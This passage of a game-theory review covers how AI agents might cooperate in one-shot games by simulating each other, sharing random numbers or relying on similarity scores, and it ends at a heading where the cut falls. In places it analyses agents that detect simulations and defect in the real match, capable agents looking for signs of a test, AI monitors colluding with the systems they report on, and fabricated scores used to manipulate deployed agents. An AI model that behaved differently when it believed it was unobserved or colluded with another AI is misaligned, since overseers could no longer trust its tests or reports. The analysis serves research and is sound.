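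When two copies meet, each run cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its move, which can start a chain of nested runs. The chance that the chain reaches *n* nested runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real match. Both programs therefore always cooperate, even if ε is 0.01 and each cooperates unconditionally only 1% of the time. The expected number of nested runs is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 in that case.

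Oesterheld compares the grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program does much the same within a single match, using nested runs in place of earlier rounds.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability *q* against the grounded FairBot. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, because it either cooperates outright or runs the opponent and copies what it sees. With 3 for the other side's cooperation and 1 for its own defection, the opponent earns, on average,

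3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

This payoff rises with *q* as long as ε is below 2/3, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 3. A second grounded FairBot always cooperates in this case, so two grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium. At ε = 2/3 the opponent earns 3 whatever it does, and above 2/3 the grounded FairBot cooperates unconditionally so often that the opponent earns more by defecting.

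The program does not need to estimate *q*, because running the opponent once gives a sample of its behaviour, and copying that sample reproduces the right probability. Policies that act partly at random, as many trained networks do, therefore need no special treatment.

A smaller ε gives more protection against defection but takes more computing time. The table gives the expected number of nested runs when two copies of the grounded FairBot meet, and the payoffs when one copy meets a program that always defects.

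| ε | Expected nested runs | Payoff to "always defect" | Payoff to the grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Filan finds it wasteful for the programs to run each other repeatedly, since the effort of finding a proof of cooperation doesn't grow in the same way. Oesterheld largely agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler could detect that the chain does nothing until it ends, and skip to the answer. Such a compiler would have to analyse the opponent's code, though, so an agent that can only run its opponent couldn't use this shortcut.

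Filan's other complaint is that the grounded FairBot cooperates with "always cooperate", even though defecting would earn it 4. Oesterheld was unsure how bad this is. A strategic principal might choose at random from a list of programs that starts with "always cooperate". Each later program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. Anyone who exploits "always cooperate" then risks being punished by the next program.

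Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of tournament entries don't work, and it makes sense to exploit those. An agent would therefore like to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the agent defected. If programs can only run each other, the agent could run the opponent and replace every call back to the agent with "defect". If programs can read each other's source code, it is less clear what the question means, because the opponent responds to the agent's program and not just to its action.

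### Meeting programs of a different design

Principals who write their programs independently might not all choose simulation. Oesterheld (2022) explains why the grounded FairBot also cooperates with proof-based programs such as DupocBot. If DupocBot cooperates, the grounded FairBot does too, because both lines of its program then lead to cooperation. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the grounded FairBot will. A proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates would therefore make the grounded FairBot cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

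PrudentBot looks for a proof that the opponent defects against "always defect", but the grounded FairBot defects against it only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to look for a proof that this probability is at least some threshold. If the threshold is no higher than 1 − ε, both programs cooperate. If, for example, ε is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.995, PrudentBot defects and the grounded FairBot cooperates only 1% of the time.

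These results depend on the grounded FairBot having short, readable code. If a principal trained a large network to act in exactly the same way, DupocBot would find no proof about the network and would defect. The network would then nearly always copy the defection. Simulation lets an agent deal with opaque opponents, but it doesn't make the agent less opaque to opponents that require proofs.

### Can agents learn to do this?

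People designed all these programs with cooperation in mind. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) tested whether learning agents would arrive at something like the grounded FairBot themselves. Each agent's policy consisted of four probabilities: the chance of predicting the opponent's action before choosing, and the chances of cooperating without a prediction, after predicting cooperation, and after predicting defection. Every agent had to act without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time, which prevented an endless regress of predictions. The payoffs were ten times those of the base game, and the agents adjusted their probabilities after each match.

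Agents that simply adjusted towards higher payoffs learned to defect. When Hutter started them close to the grounded FairBot, they cooperated at first, but began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that copies but occasionally acts at random, cooperating unconditionally earns a slightly higher payoff than copying, because it avoids rounds of retaliation. The agents therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation until defecting against them yields a higher payoff than cooperating with them.

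Hutter also used LOLA, a 2018 method in which each learner accounts for how its own adjustment will affect the opponent's next one. After 1,000 steps, these agents had an average payoff of about 29, compared with 30 for full cooperation. The failure to cooperate that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite therefore applies to the plain learners, not to the LOLA agents.

The same method did much worse in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. An agent that looked further ahead could push its opponent into giving way, and in some versions of the method two such agents both held firm and got the worst outcome.

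This evidence is early and comes from tiny agents. Hutter computed the outcomes from a formula, so no agent ran another, and each policy was a handful of numbers rather than a neural network. The learners that cooperated also needed to know how their opponents' parameters would change, which is much more than being able to run them.

### Three players

Oesterheld's program generalises to other two-player games. With probability ε it plays an opening action, and otherwise it runs the opponent and responds to the opponent's action by a fixed rule. This covers strategies for repeated games that depend only on the opponent's last move, but not strategies with longer memories, such as grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects.

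The construction fails with three players, because each program has two opponents to run. Each run starts about two more, so the runs multiply faster than they end. A program either stops at once, with probability ε, or needs both of its runs to finish, so the probability *h* that it ever finishes satisfies *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². The relevant solution for small ε is *h* = ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.01, a program has only about a 1% chance of ever producing an answer.

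Sometimes a program needs to run only one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1 and each defector keeps 2, provided ε, the probability that a program cooperates without running anyone, is at most 1/3. A player that sees a defection responds by defecting, which hurts everyone, so it doesn't matter who defected first.

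In another of their examples, running the opponent is not enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can punish either of them, but only by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. Suppose Player 1 runs Player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected first, or may be punishing a defection by Player 3. Player 1 cannot tell which, and if it punishes the wrong player, the 3 goes to the one who defected first.

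### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues propose making all the simulated programs stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is zero, the program plays its opening action. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with numbers removed from the front, and reacts to what they do.

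Suppose ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.80, 0.004. Three numbers come before the first one below ε, so the programs in the real match act as if they were in the fourth round of a repeated game. To find out what happens in the third round, they run all the programs on the list starting at 0.35. For the second round they start at 0.80, and for the first at 0.004, where every program plays an opening action. Each run belongs to an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process must end. A simulated program cannot detect whether numbers have been removed from the front of its list, so it cannot detect that it is in a simulation.

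The programs are in effect playing an imagined repeated game in which only the last round is real. They have access to the whole history, so they can identify who defected first and punish that player. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem. If ε is small enough, such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player strictly more than its minimax payoff, including outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices.

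Many of the runs are duplicates. If the programs repeat them all, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs finish with probability 1. Storing and reusing results makes the expected running time finite.

The programs also have to agree on more than Oesterheld's original programs did. Filan worried about this because there are many public sources of random numbers and many ways to use them. Oesterheld replied that programs with slightly different values of ε still finish, but their interaction no longer matches a repeated game, and some of the results depend on exact coordination. Programs must also punish any player whose program uses its own random numbers. Filan thought players might not expect this, since one could regard private randomness as a private matter.

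The principals could supply the random numbers themselves. Each would put a random string of bits into its program, and the programs would combine the strings and expand the result into a long list. No principal can bias the combination if another chooses its string at random. But finite strings allow only finitely many lists, so there is a last possible round. A program that detected this round could infer that it was in the real match and defect without being punished. Cooper and colleagues hope that, with long strings, exploiting this would take too much computation.

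### What simulation cannot reach

Without shared random numbers, the folk theorem fails. In the counterexample, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold to divide. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves any cooperating pirate with nothing. If all three defect, only the first two get 14. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire one, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. If only one does, the lawyer cannot stop a defector.

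The punishment therefore works only if two pirates hire the lawyer at the same time. Programs that compare texts can coordinate this way because both detect that the third program's text is different. So can programs with a shared list, because their simulations show the same defection. In both cases, a defector can expect 9 instead of 10, so cooperation is stable.

Suppose each program has only its own random numbers, and all three use the construction from the previous section. Pirate 1 switches to a program that defects with probability 3/4. The program bases its choice on a random number that stays the same throughout any one pirate's simulations, so that pirate learns nothing new by running it more than once. Pirates 2 and 3 each see a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what Pirate 1 actually does, so the probability that both hire the lawyer is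 at most 9/16.

If Pirate 1 defects, it gets 9 when both have hired the lawyer and 14 otherwise, for an average of about 11.19. If it cooperates, it gets 9 or 10, for an average of about 9.44. Overall it averages 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others respond to defection by defecting themselves, Pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

More sophisticated simulation doesn't help. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use the other programs only by running them, with inputs limited to the submitted programs and others of the same type. Without this limit, a program could run its opponent against something like CliqueBot and might learn the opponent's text from its reaction.

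For any given random numbers, such a program simulates to some greatest depth. If a pirate defects whenever its depth is at least *t*, only pirates that reach depth *t* + 1 can detect this. Let *t* be the largest depth that Pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose Pirate 1 defects whenever its depth is at least *t*. Even if Pirate 3 always notices, deterring this requires Pirate 2 to reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But Pirate 2 could then defect whenever its depth is at least *t* + 1, and deterring that requires Pirate 1 to reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of *t*, so full cooperation cannot be an equilibrium.

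The base game doesn't have this problem because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two actions. For games with payoffs of this form, it doesn't matter whether punishers act at the same moment, and Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared random numbers. Their example in which Player 1 must punish the right player also has this form, and full cooperation is stable there if ε is below 1/6.

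In other games, it is still unknown exactly which outcomes simulation can reach. Sometimes it helps if only one side simulates. In one trust game, the first player can keep 3 or send it to the second player, who receives 6 and can either keep everything or return 4. Suppose the second player's program returns the 4 with probability *x*, and the first player runs it once and sends the money if that run returns the 4. The second player then earns *x*(6 − 4*x*) on average, which is highest at *x* = 3/4, so the second player does best by keeping everything a quarter of the time. If the first player instead requires two independent runs to return the 4, the second player earns *x*²(6 − 4*x*) on average, which is highest at *x* = 1. The first player can run the program twice without trouble because it doesn't simulate anyone.

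### Watching the same simulation

Another way to make simulations agree is to show all the agents the same one. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study a device that runs the agents against each other and shows them the result before they act.

A single simulation wouldn't be enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have watched one know they are in the real match, so they defect regardless of what they saw, and the simulated agents then have no reason to cooperate either. The device therefore shows the simulated agents a simulation of their own, and repeats this at each level, with a small chance of stopping each time.

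Suppose the chance of refusal is 1% and both agents cooperate until they see a defection, then defect. An agent that has seen only cooperation below it doesn't know whether it is real or whether another pair is watching. If it defects, it gets 4 with probability 0.01, because it might be real. Otherwise the agents above see the defection and defect too, and the real match pays 1. This averages 1.03, against 3 for cooperating. (The agents care only about payoffs in the real match.)

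Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, for any number of players, so it has the same folk theorem and the same bad equilibria. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one agent could force another to accept exploitation at every tenth level.

A fixed limit on the number of levels of simulation would prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that saw the maximum number of levels below it would know that it was not being simulated and would defect. Agents one level down would expect this and defect too, and so on. Cooperation therefore requires that another level always be possible, which no real computing budget strictly allows.

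### When simulation costs money

In many dealings, only one side can simulate the other, and it has to pay to do so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is considering letting an AI from the company Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes both the savings and the profit, $150,000 in total. Without simulation, Alice expects to lose her money, so she walks away.

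Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble's AI defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. By trusting blindly, she loses an extra $7,000 on average, which equals the price of a simulation, so she is willing to mix the two. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and averages the same by defecting, which has a one-in-six chance of earning $150,000. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

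When Alice gives up less payoff to simulate Bobble, Bobble defects less often. Alice doesn't simulate more often, because her rate depends on Bobble's payoffs, which haven't changed. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount, both players can gain whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation.

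Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. In another of their examples, two people can start a business together, and one of them then protects the profits with a password. If the other can simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money, so the business never starts.

This sort of simulation does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator picks the best action given what it has learned, and in this game defecting is always best. The grounded FairBot supports cooperation because its principal commits in advance to a program that copies the opponent even when defecting would give a higher payoff.

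### What has to be true of the run

Running the opponent's program, like reading its source code, works only if that program is the one that plays. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other party might hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it.

The agent must also be able to restart the opponent in the same state the opponent will be in when the match begins. An opponent that remembers earlier runs, or just counts them, could cooperate in the first few and defect later. Programs in a program game start fresh each time, but a deployed AI agent may keep notes or learn from experience.

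The simulated opponent needs the same input as in the real match. This is easy to provide when the input is a program's text and a list of numbers. Kovarik and colleagues describe two donors who each submit a program to a trusted third party. The third party runs the programs in nested simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs choose. The programs receive only numbers, so they cannot distinguish a simulation from the run that determines the donations. If the programs had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

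Finally, the opponent must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation. An opponent that could always tell would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match, earning 4 and leaving the grounded FairBot with 0. Even imperfect detection may let the opponent gain by defecting. Suppose it recognises a fraction *r* of simulations, never mistakes the real match for one, and cooperates only when it recognises a simulation. It earns 3(ε + (1 − ε)*r*) + 1 on average, which exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation when *r* is above a threshold that, for small ε, is slightly below 2/3.

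Kovarik and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to fooling a computer program, because its input is a stream of bits that someone else can reproduce. In practice, they expect this to become much harder the more contact the agent has with the outside world, and capable agents may look for signs of a test.

Even where all this is possible, the other side has to agree to it. A company may be reluctant to let a rival run its model without limit on inputs the rival chooses, because the answers could reveal trade secrets or private information.

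## The view that a measure of similarity is enough

A company that refuses to let a rival run its model might still let a third party compare the two models and announce a single number for how different they are, because that number reveals very little about either model. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (NeurIPS 2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Roger Grosse, Vincent Conitzer and Jakob Foerster argue that such a number can make cooperation stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and that neural networks can learn to use it.

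### Compare first, then act

In their version of the game, a policy takes a number as its only input and returns an action, or a probability for each action. A difference measure is a rule that takes two policies and returns two numbers, one for each player. The game has three steps:

1. Each principal submits a policy. Call the policies π₁ and π₂.
2. The difference measure takes both policies and returns d₁ and d₂, which may include random noise.
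3. The first player plays π₁(d₁), the second plays π₂(d₂), and the base game's table gives the payoffs.

Equilibrium is defined as in the program game. A principal who changes its policy can again change the opponent's action, but only by changing the number that the opponent's policy receives.

Using a number also avoids the circularity that makes a behavioural CliqueBot impossible. That circularity arises because a program's behaviour includes its responses to opponents that respond to it. In the difference game, a policy's behaviour is fully described by a list of actions, one for each number, such as "cooperate at 0, cooperate at 0.1, defect at 0.2". The list doesn't refer to any opponent, so a third party can compare two policies' lists before the match and then look up each policy's action for the resulting number.

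Unlike the program X, a policy in the difference game cannot single out one opponent by its text. The closest equivalent is a policy that defects at a difference of 0 and cooperates at any other difference. Without noise, two copies of this policy have a difference of 0, so both defect, which is bad for their principals but not a contradiction.

### Choosing a threshold

In the paper's simplest example, each principal chooses only a threshold θ. Its policy cooperates if the number it receives is at most θ and defects otherwise. This number is the distance between the two thresholds, |θ₁ − θ₂|, plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each player.

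If both thresholds are 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both players always cooperate and get 3.

If the first principal lowers its threshold from 1 to 1 − δ, for some small δ, its policy cooperates only if δ plus the noise is at most 1 − δ, that is, if the noise is at most 1 − 2δ. It therefore defects with probability 2δ. The second policy still has a threshold of 1, but it also receives a number that is higher by δ, so it defects with probability δ. In the base game, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 when the other player defects. The first principal's payoff therefore changes by 2δ − 3δ = −δ, so the deviation leaves it worse off.

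The table shows what happens when the second threshold stays at 1 and the first one varies.

| First threshold | First player cooperates | Second player cooperates | First player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the first policy already defects every time. Lowering the threshold further gains it nothing and makes the opponent less cooperative.

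Mutual cooperation is one of many equilibria. By the same calculation, any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 are stable. If both are 0.4, for example, each player cooperates 40% of the time and averages 1.8. If both are 0 or lower, both players always defect.

The calculation also shows that this kind of cooperation depends on the payoffs. When a principal lowers its threshold slightly, its own defection rises by two units for each unit the opponent's rises. If defecting is worth 1, the other player's cooperation must therefore be worth at least 2 for cooperation to be an equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where it is worth only 1.5, two CliqueBots would still be in equilibrium, but with this difference measure both players defect in every equilibrium.

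The amount of noise makes no difference in this example, because doubling the noise and both thresholds leaves every probability unchanged, but the shape of the noise does matter. If the noise has no upper limit, no threshold guarantees cooperation, and full cooperation is not an equilibrium. For bell-shaped noise and cooperation worth exactly 2, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that stable thresholds are equal and no higher than the noise's most likely value, so each player cooperates at most half the time. The same noise reduces cooperation far less in the base game, where cooperation is worth 3. With standard normal noise, two thresholds of 1.5 are in equilibrium, and each player cooperates about 93% of the time.

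### Which outcomes a number can support

The paper also proves a folk theorem, by which an outcome of the base game is an equilibrium outcome of some difference game exactly when it gives every player at least its minimax payoff. Tennenholtz's theorem for program games has the same condition, so players who observe only a single number can sustain the same equilibrium outcomes as players who read each other's full source code.

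To prove this, take any outcome that meets the condition. Each principal submits a policy that plays its part in the outcome if the measured difference is at most 1/2, and otherwise holds the opponent to its minimax payoff. The difference measure returns 0 if the principals submitted exactly these two policies, and 1 if either submitted anything else. A principal that deviates therefore gets at most its minimax payoff. The other direction works as in Tennenholtz's theorem, because a principal can always submit a policy that ignores the measured difference.

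The proof defines its difference measure to produce an outcome chosen in advance. Suppose the chosen outcome is that the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates two thirds of the time, for average payoffs of 2 and about 3.33. The measure that supports this outcome puts two different policies at a distance of 0 and two copies of the first policy at a distance of 1. Hardly anyone would call that a measure of difference. The folk theorem therefore shows that some measure can support the chosen outcome, which is much weaker than a guarantee about any measure that people would actually use.

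A second theorem deals with more natural measures. It covers policies that have one threshold, with one (possibly random) action at or below it and another above it, and it makes five assumptions:

- The base game is the same from both players' positions.
- Each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on the other's, as in the base game.
- The measure treats the players alike. Swapping the two policies, or swapping who receives which number, makes no difference to how likely each result is.
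- Nothing is closer to a policy than its own copy.
- A principal can play whatever it likes while making its policy look as different as possible from the opponent's. A high number therefore tells the opponent nothing about what the policy will do.

Under these assumptions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that cannot be improved on, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other. All such equilibria therefore have the same pair of payoffs, and no other equilibrium gives either player more. This rules out the unequal outcome with payoffs of 2 and 3.33, and the principals no longer have to bargain over which of the best equilibria to play.

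Roughly, the proof first shows that equilibrium policies treat similar opponents at least as well as dissimilar ones. A principal that earns less than its opponent could then usually do better by submitting a copy of the opponent's policy.

The theorem fails without the assumption that payoffs are a simple sum. Suppose, for example, that two players who cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma must also play Chicken for an extra payoff. A similarity signal can get both players to cooperate, but it doesn't determine who gives way in Chicken, so there are two best equilibria that favour different players.

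The players must also receive equally accurate numbers. Suppose the second player's number is wrongly high 5% of the time, even when the policies are copies. The second player then defects 5% of the time and averages 3.05, while the first averages 2.85, so the player with worse information does better. The first player cannot respond, because any change to its policy would make the second player always defect.

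This theorem is about equal payoffs, and it doesn't guarantee that the best equilibrium is cooperative. A measure that always returns the same number meets all the theorem's conditions on measures, but the best payoff it allows in the base game is 1 for each player.

### Training networks to use the number

A threshold policy is a single number, but a network has thousands of weights, and cooperating may itself be a complicated skill. To test whether networks can learn to cooperate based on similarity, the researchers built a high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's action is a function that takes ten numbers and returns three. One fixed function, built from sine waves, counts as full cooperation, and another counts as full defection.

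A player does better the closer its own function is to the defecting one and the closer its opponent's is to the cooperative one, with the opponent's function counting five times as much. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its victim −6. Adding 6 to every payoff gives the base game with cooperation worth 5 instead of 3, so the incentives were fairly favourable to cooperation.

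Each policy was a network with 8,964 weights. Its inputs were the ten numbers and the perceived difference from its opponent. To compute the difference, the researchers ran both networks on 50 sampled inputs, took the average distance between their outputs, and added noise between 0 and 0.1. Each sampled input included a value for the perceived difference, so the measure covered how the networks would respond to different degrees of similarity.

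In the main phase of training, the two networks took turns, each adjusting its weights to get a higher payoff against the other's current weights. They did this for 1,000 turns. Networks that started this phase with random weights ended up defecting.

The remedy was a short pretraining phase that the paper calls "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random", or CCDR. Each network trained alone for 100 steps to maximise the sum of its payoffs against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. A copy does whatever the network does, so the network does best against it by cooperating. A random network rarely rewards cooperation, so defecting is the best reply. To do well against both, the network must use the perceived difference to tell its copy from random networks. On a 2020 laptop, pretraining took about 30 seconds per network, compared with about three hours for the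 main phase.

| | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 26 | 28 |
| Runs that ended in partial cooperation | 0 | 26 |
| Average payoff over all runs | −5.257 | about −2.77 |
| Standard deviation | 0.198 | about 1.19 |

An average of −2.77 is about 56% of the way from full defection to full cooperation. The runs varied widely, and in the worst of the 26 successes a player got −4.854, barely better than mutual defection. Within a run, the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as one would expect from the theorem about equal payoffs.

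The final networks also seem to be in equilibrium, at least locally. The researchers made 10,000 small random changes to the weights of each network. In one successful run, three of these changes improved the network's payoff, and in the others none did. Right after pretraining, nearly half of such changes improved it. The test would miss a large, well-planned deviation, the kind that a principal with time and money would look for.

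Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues attribute the failure without pretraining to a bootstrapping problem. Cooperating only with similar opponents is the best reply to an opponent that does the same, but defecting is better against almost any other opponent. A network with random weights would have to find the complicated cooperative function and the right use of the perceived difference at the same time, and neither network would gain until both had done so.

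LOLA, the method that had worked for Hutter's tiny agents, sometimes led to cooperation here without pretraining. But of the 128 settings the researchers tried, only six produced partial cooperation in at least three of five runs. The best of the six succeeded in 12 of 20 further runs, and in seven of those 12 the cooperation was unstable. Some pairs of networks learned to cooperate and later stopped.

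The paper describes several limits of CCDR. Networks cooperate almost fully after pretraining but quickly lose much of that cooperation in the main phase. In many games, the best reply to a random opponent does badly against a rational one, so pretraining would teach the wrong behaviour. A network that has learned to tell its copy from a random network may also be unable to tell a cooperative opponent from one trained to defect, and may then cooperate with opponents that are too different from it. As in the threshold example, cooperation has to fall steeply enough with perceived difference that an agent loses more than it gains by defecting slightly more.

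### Who measures, and on which inputs

The main objection to this view is that someone has to supply the measure of similarity and both sides have to believe it. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that the earlier work assumes a credible signal without explaining how anyone would produce one.

At a minimum, the signal must depend on the policies themselves. Suppose that each principal instead picks a tag between 1 and 100 along with a policy that responds to the opponent's tag. Nothing stops a principal from choosing any tag it likes and defecting anyway, so in every equilibrium both players always defect. A shared brand name is a tag in this sense unless having it restricts what the agent does. (Biologists have found that simulated populations with tags can keep up some cooperation for a while, as new cooperative tags appear faster than defectors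 take them over, but that is not an equilibrium.)

A number that does depend on the policies may still be open to tampering. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* models this with a game in which each player tries to set the opponent's reading to 0, and a failed attempt leaves no trace. In the base game with two thresholds of 1, let *s* be the probability that tampering succeeds. A principal that switches to always defecting then averages up to 1 + 3*s*, because its opponent still cooperates whenever the tampering works. That exceeds 3 once *s* is above two thirds, so cooperation can survive a fairly unreliable signal. But the principals must know roughly how unreliable it is, and an opponent with a new way of tampering has an incentive to hide it.

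The choice of inputs is at least as serious a problem. In the experiment with networks, the ten-number inputs used to measure the difference were the same ones that determined the payoffs, so a network couldn't behave well on the tested inputs and defect on others. A third party comparing two commercial models would have to guess which situations the models will face, and more samples of the wrong kind wouldn't help.

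An appendix to the paper contains an example in which testing on more inputs makes matters worse. In it, the probability of cooperation falls linearly from 1 at a perceived difference of 0 to 0 at some value *a*. The difference measure averages the gap between the two policies' probabilities of cooperating over all perceived differences from 0 to *K*, then adds noise between 0 and ε.

Two nearly identical policies in practice receive only numbers between 0 and about ε. A principal can therefore cooperate less within this band and leave its policy unchanged everywhere else. The band is a small part of the tested range, so the average gap grows very little, but the extra defection takes effect in every match. If the other player's cooperation is worth *G*, two policies of this shape are in equilibrium only if 1 + *aK*/ε ≤ *G*.

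The table applies this condition to the base game, with *G* = 3 and noise of up to 0.1.

| Perceived differences tested | Largest stable *a* | How often each player then cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 95% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 87.5% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 75% |

Testing over a wider range forces the policies to be less tolerant, so they defect more often because of noise alone. If the range goes up to 2, no policy of this shape works. The extra tests are accurate, but they reduce the weight of the few that bear on the match. A better measure would give most weight to the inputs that are likely to come up, but the third party would need to know which inputs those are.

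The researchers name more realistic signals as the natural next step. They conjecture that agents could cooperate on the basis of similarity if they could establish that similar learning procedures had produced them. Somebody would then have to inspect the agents' training instead of comparing their outputs, but a principal might find the training harder to fake.

### How much the signal must reveal

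Later work examined how informative a signal has to be. Duclaux and colleagues took the eight programs from their simulated populations and replaced the opponent's source code with a belief that assigned a probability to each of the eight possible opponents. The payoffs were those of the base game minus 1. A program cooperated if its belief gave a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. The researchers call α the program's caution.

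They varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the signal removed, from none to all of it. One set of signals was based on behaviour, measured by the number of opponents that two programs treat differently. The other was based on how similar the programs' code was.

Cooperation appeared abruptly. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. For programs with a caution of 0.5, the threshold was only 14% for behavioural signals and 7% for signals based on code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only if the signal identified the opponent completely.

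So a signal can leave out most of the information about an opponent and still support full cooperation. In this small world, though, behaviour had no advantage over code at a caution of 0.5, since a behavioural signal had to remove twice as much uncertainty as a signal about code. The single sharp threshold also depends on what one assumes about the pairings whose outcome nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single cut-off. Everyone in this world also knows the list of eight programs in advance, whereas a principal that trains a network can submit something nobody has seen before.

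Duclaux and colleagues also imagine that the signal comes from a designer, who decides what agents can learn about each other and may want to prevent cooperation. For example, if one AI system has the job of reporting another's misconduct, cooperation between the two amounts to collusion. To prevent this, the designer would keep the signal below the threshold. In these simulations, a change of one percentage point could determine whether the agents cooperate.

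### A score that does not move

Kundu and colleagues propose a different theory, in which the similarity score is fixed before anyone chooses. The score *b* is the probability that, if one player switches to another strategy, the other player makes the same switch. An outcome in which both players use the same strategy is stable if neither would want to switch, given that the other would follow with probability *b*.

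Suppose that both players in the base game cooperate and one considers defecting. With probability *b* the other defects too and the first player gets 1. Otherwise the first player gets 4. The average payoff is 4 − 3*b*, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if *b* is above one third. Above that value, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome, and below it only mutual defection is stable. At *b* = 0 the theory gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 the players choose whatever is best for two exact copies.

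A given similarity score provides a weaker guarantee when there are more players. If each of two opponents would independently follow a switch with probability 0.5, both follow only a quarter of the time. Kundu and colleagues prove that, when all scores equal *b*, a player's payoff in a stable outcome of an *n*-player game falls short of its payoff under the best common strategy by at most (1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) times the range of its payoffs. With a score of 0.95, this limit is 5% of the range for two players and about 37% for ten. Some games have no stable outcome for scores strictly between 0 and 1.

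In the difference game, a principal that submits a more selfish policy changes the measured similarity, and the opponent's policy responds, so ordinary self-interest is enough to keep both principals cooperating. In the theory with a fixed score, by contrast, defecting does not change the score. Cooperating then makes sense only to a player that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, and many decision theorists reject that reasoning.

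A score of this kind also offers less protection. A principal can secretly change its agent's behaviour and keep its high score without losing anything, unless somebody measures again. The risk is also practical, because some of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated even when the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. They warn that somebody could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents, and advise against deploying unverifiable signals.

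## The view that agents can learn about each other during play

On this view, agents that meet more than once can rely on the record of play alone, because they see how the opponent acts in every round. They don't need a similarity score from outside, the opponent's source code, a copy of the opponent to run or a mediator that both sides trust.

Such a record can lead to cooperation through two separate mechanisms. In similarity inference, an agent notices that the opponent behaves as it does, and takes its own leaning towards cooperation as evidence that the opponent will cooperate too. This can work even for agents that care only about the present round. In reciprocity, an agent cooperates because the opponent will repay it in later rounds, which can work even between agents that have nothing in common.

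### An agent that predicts its own actions

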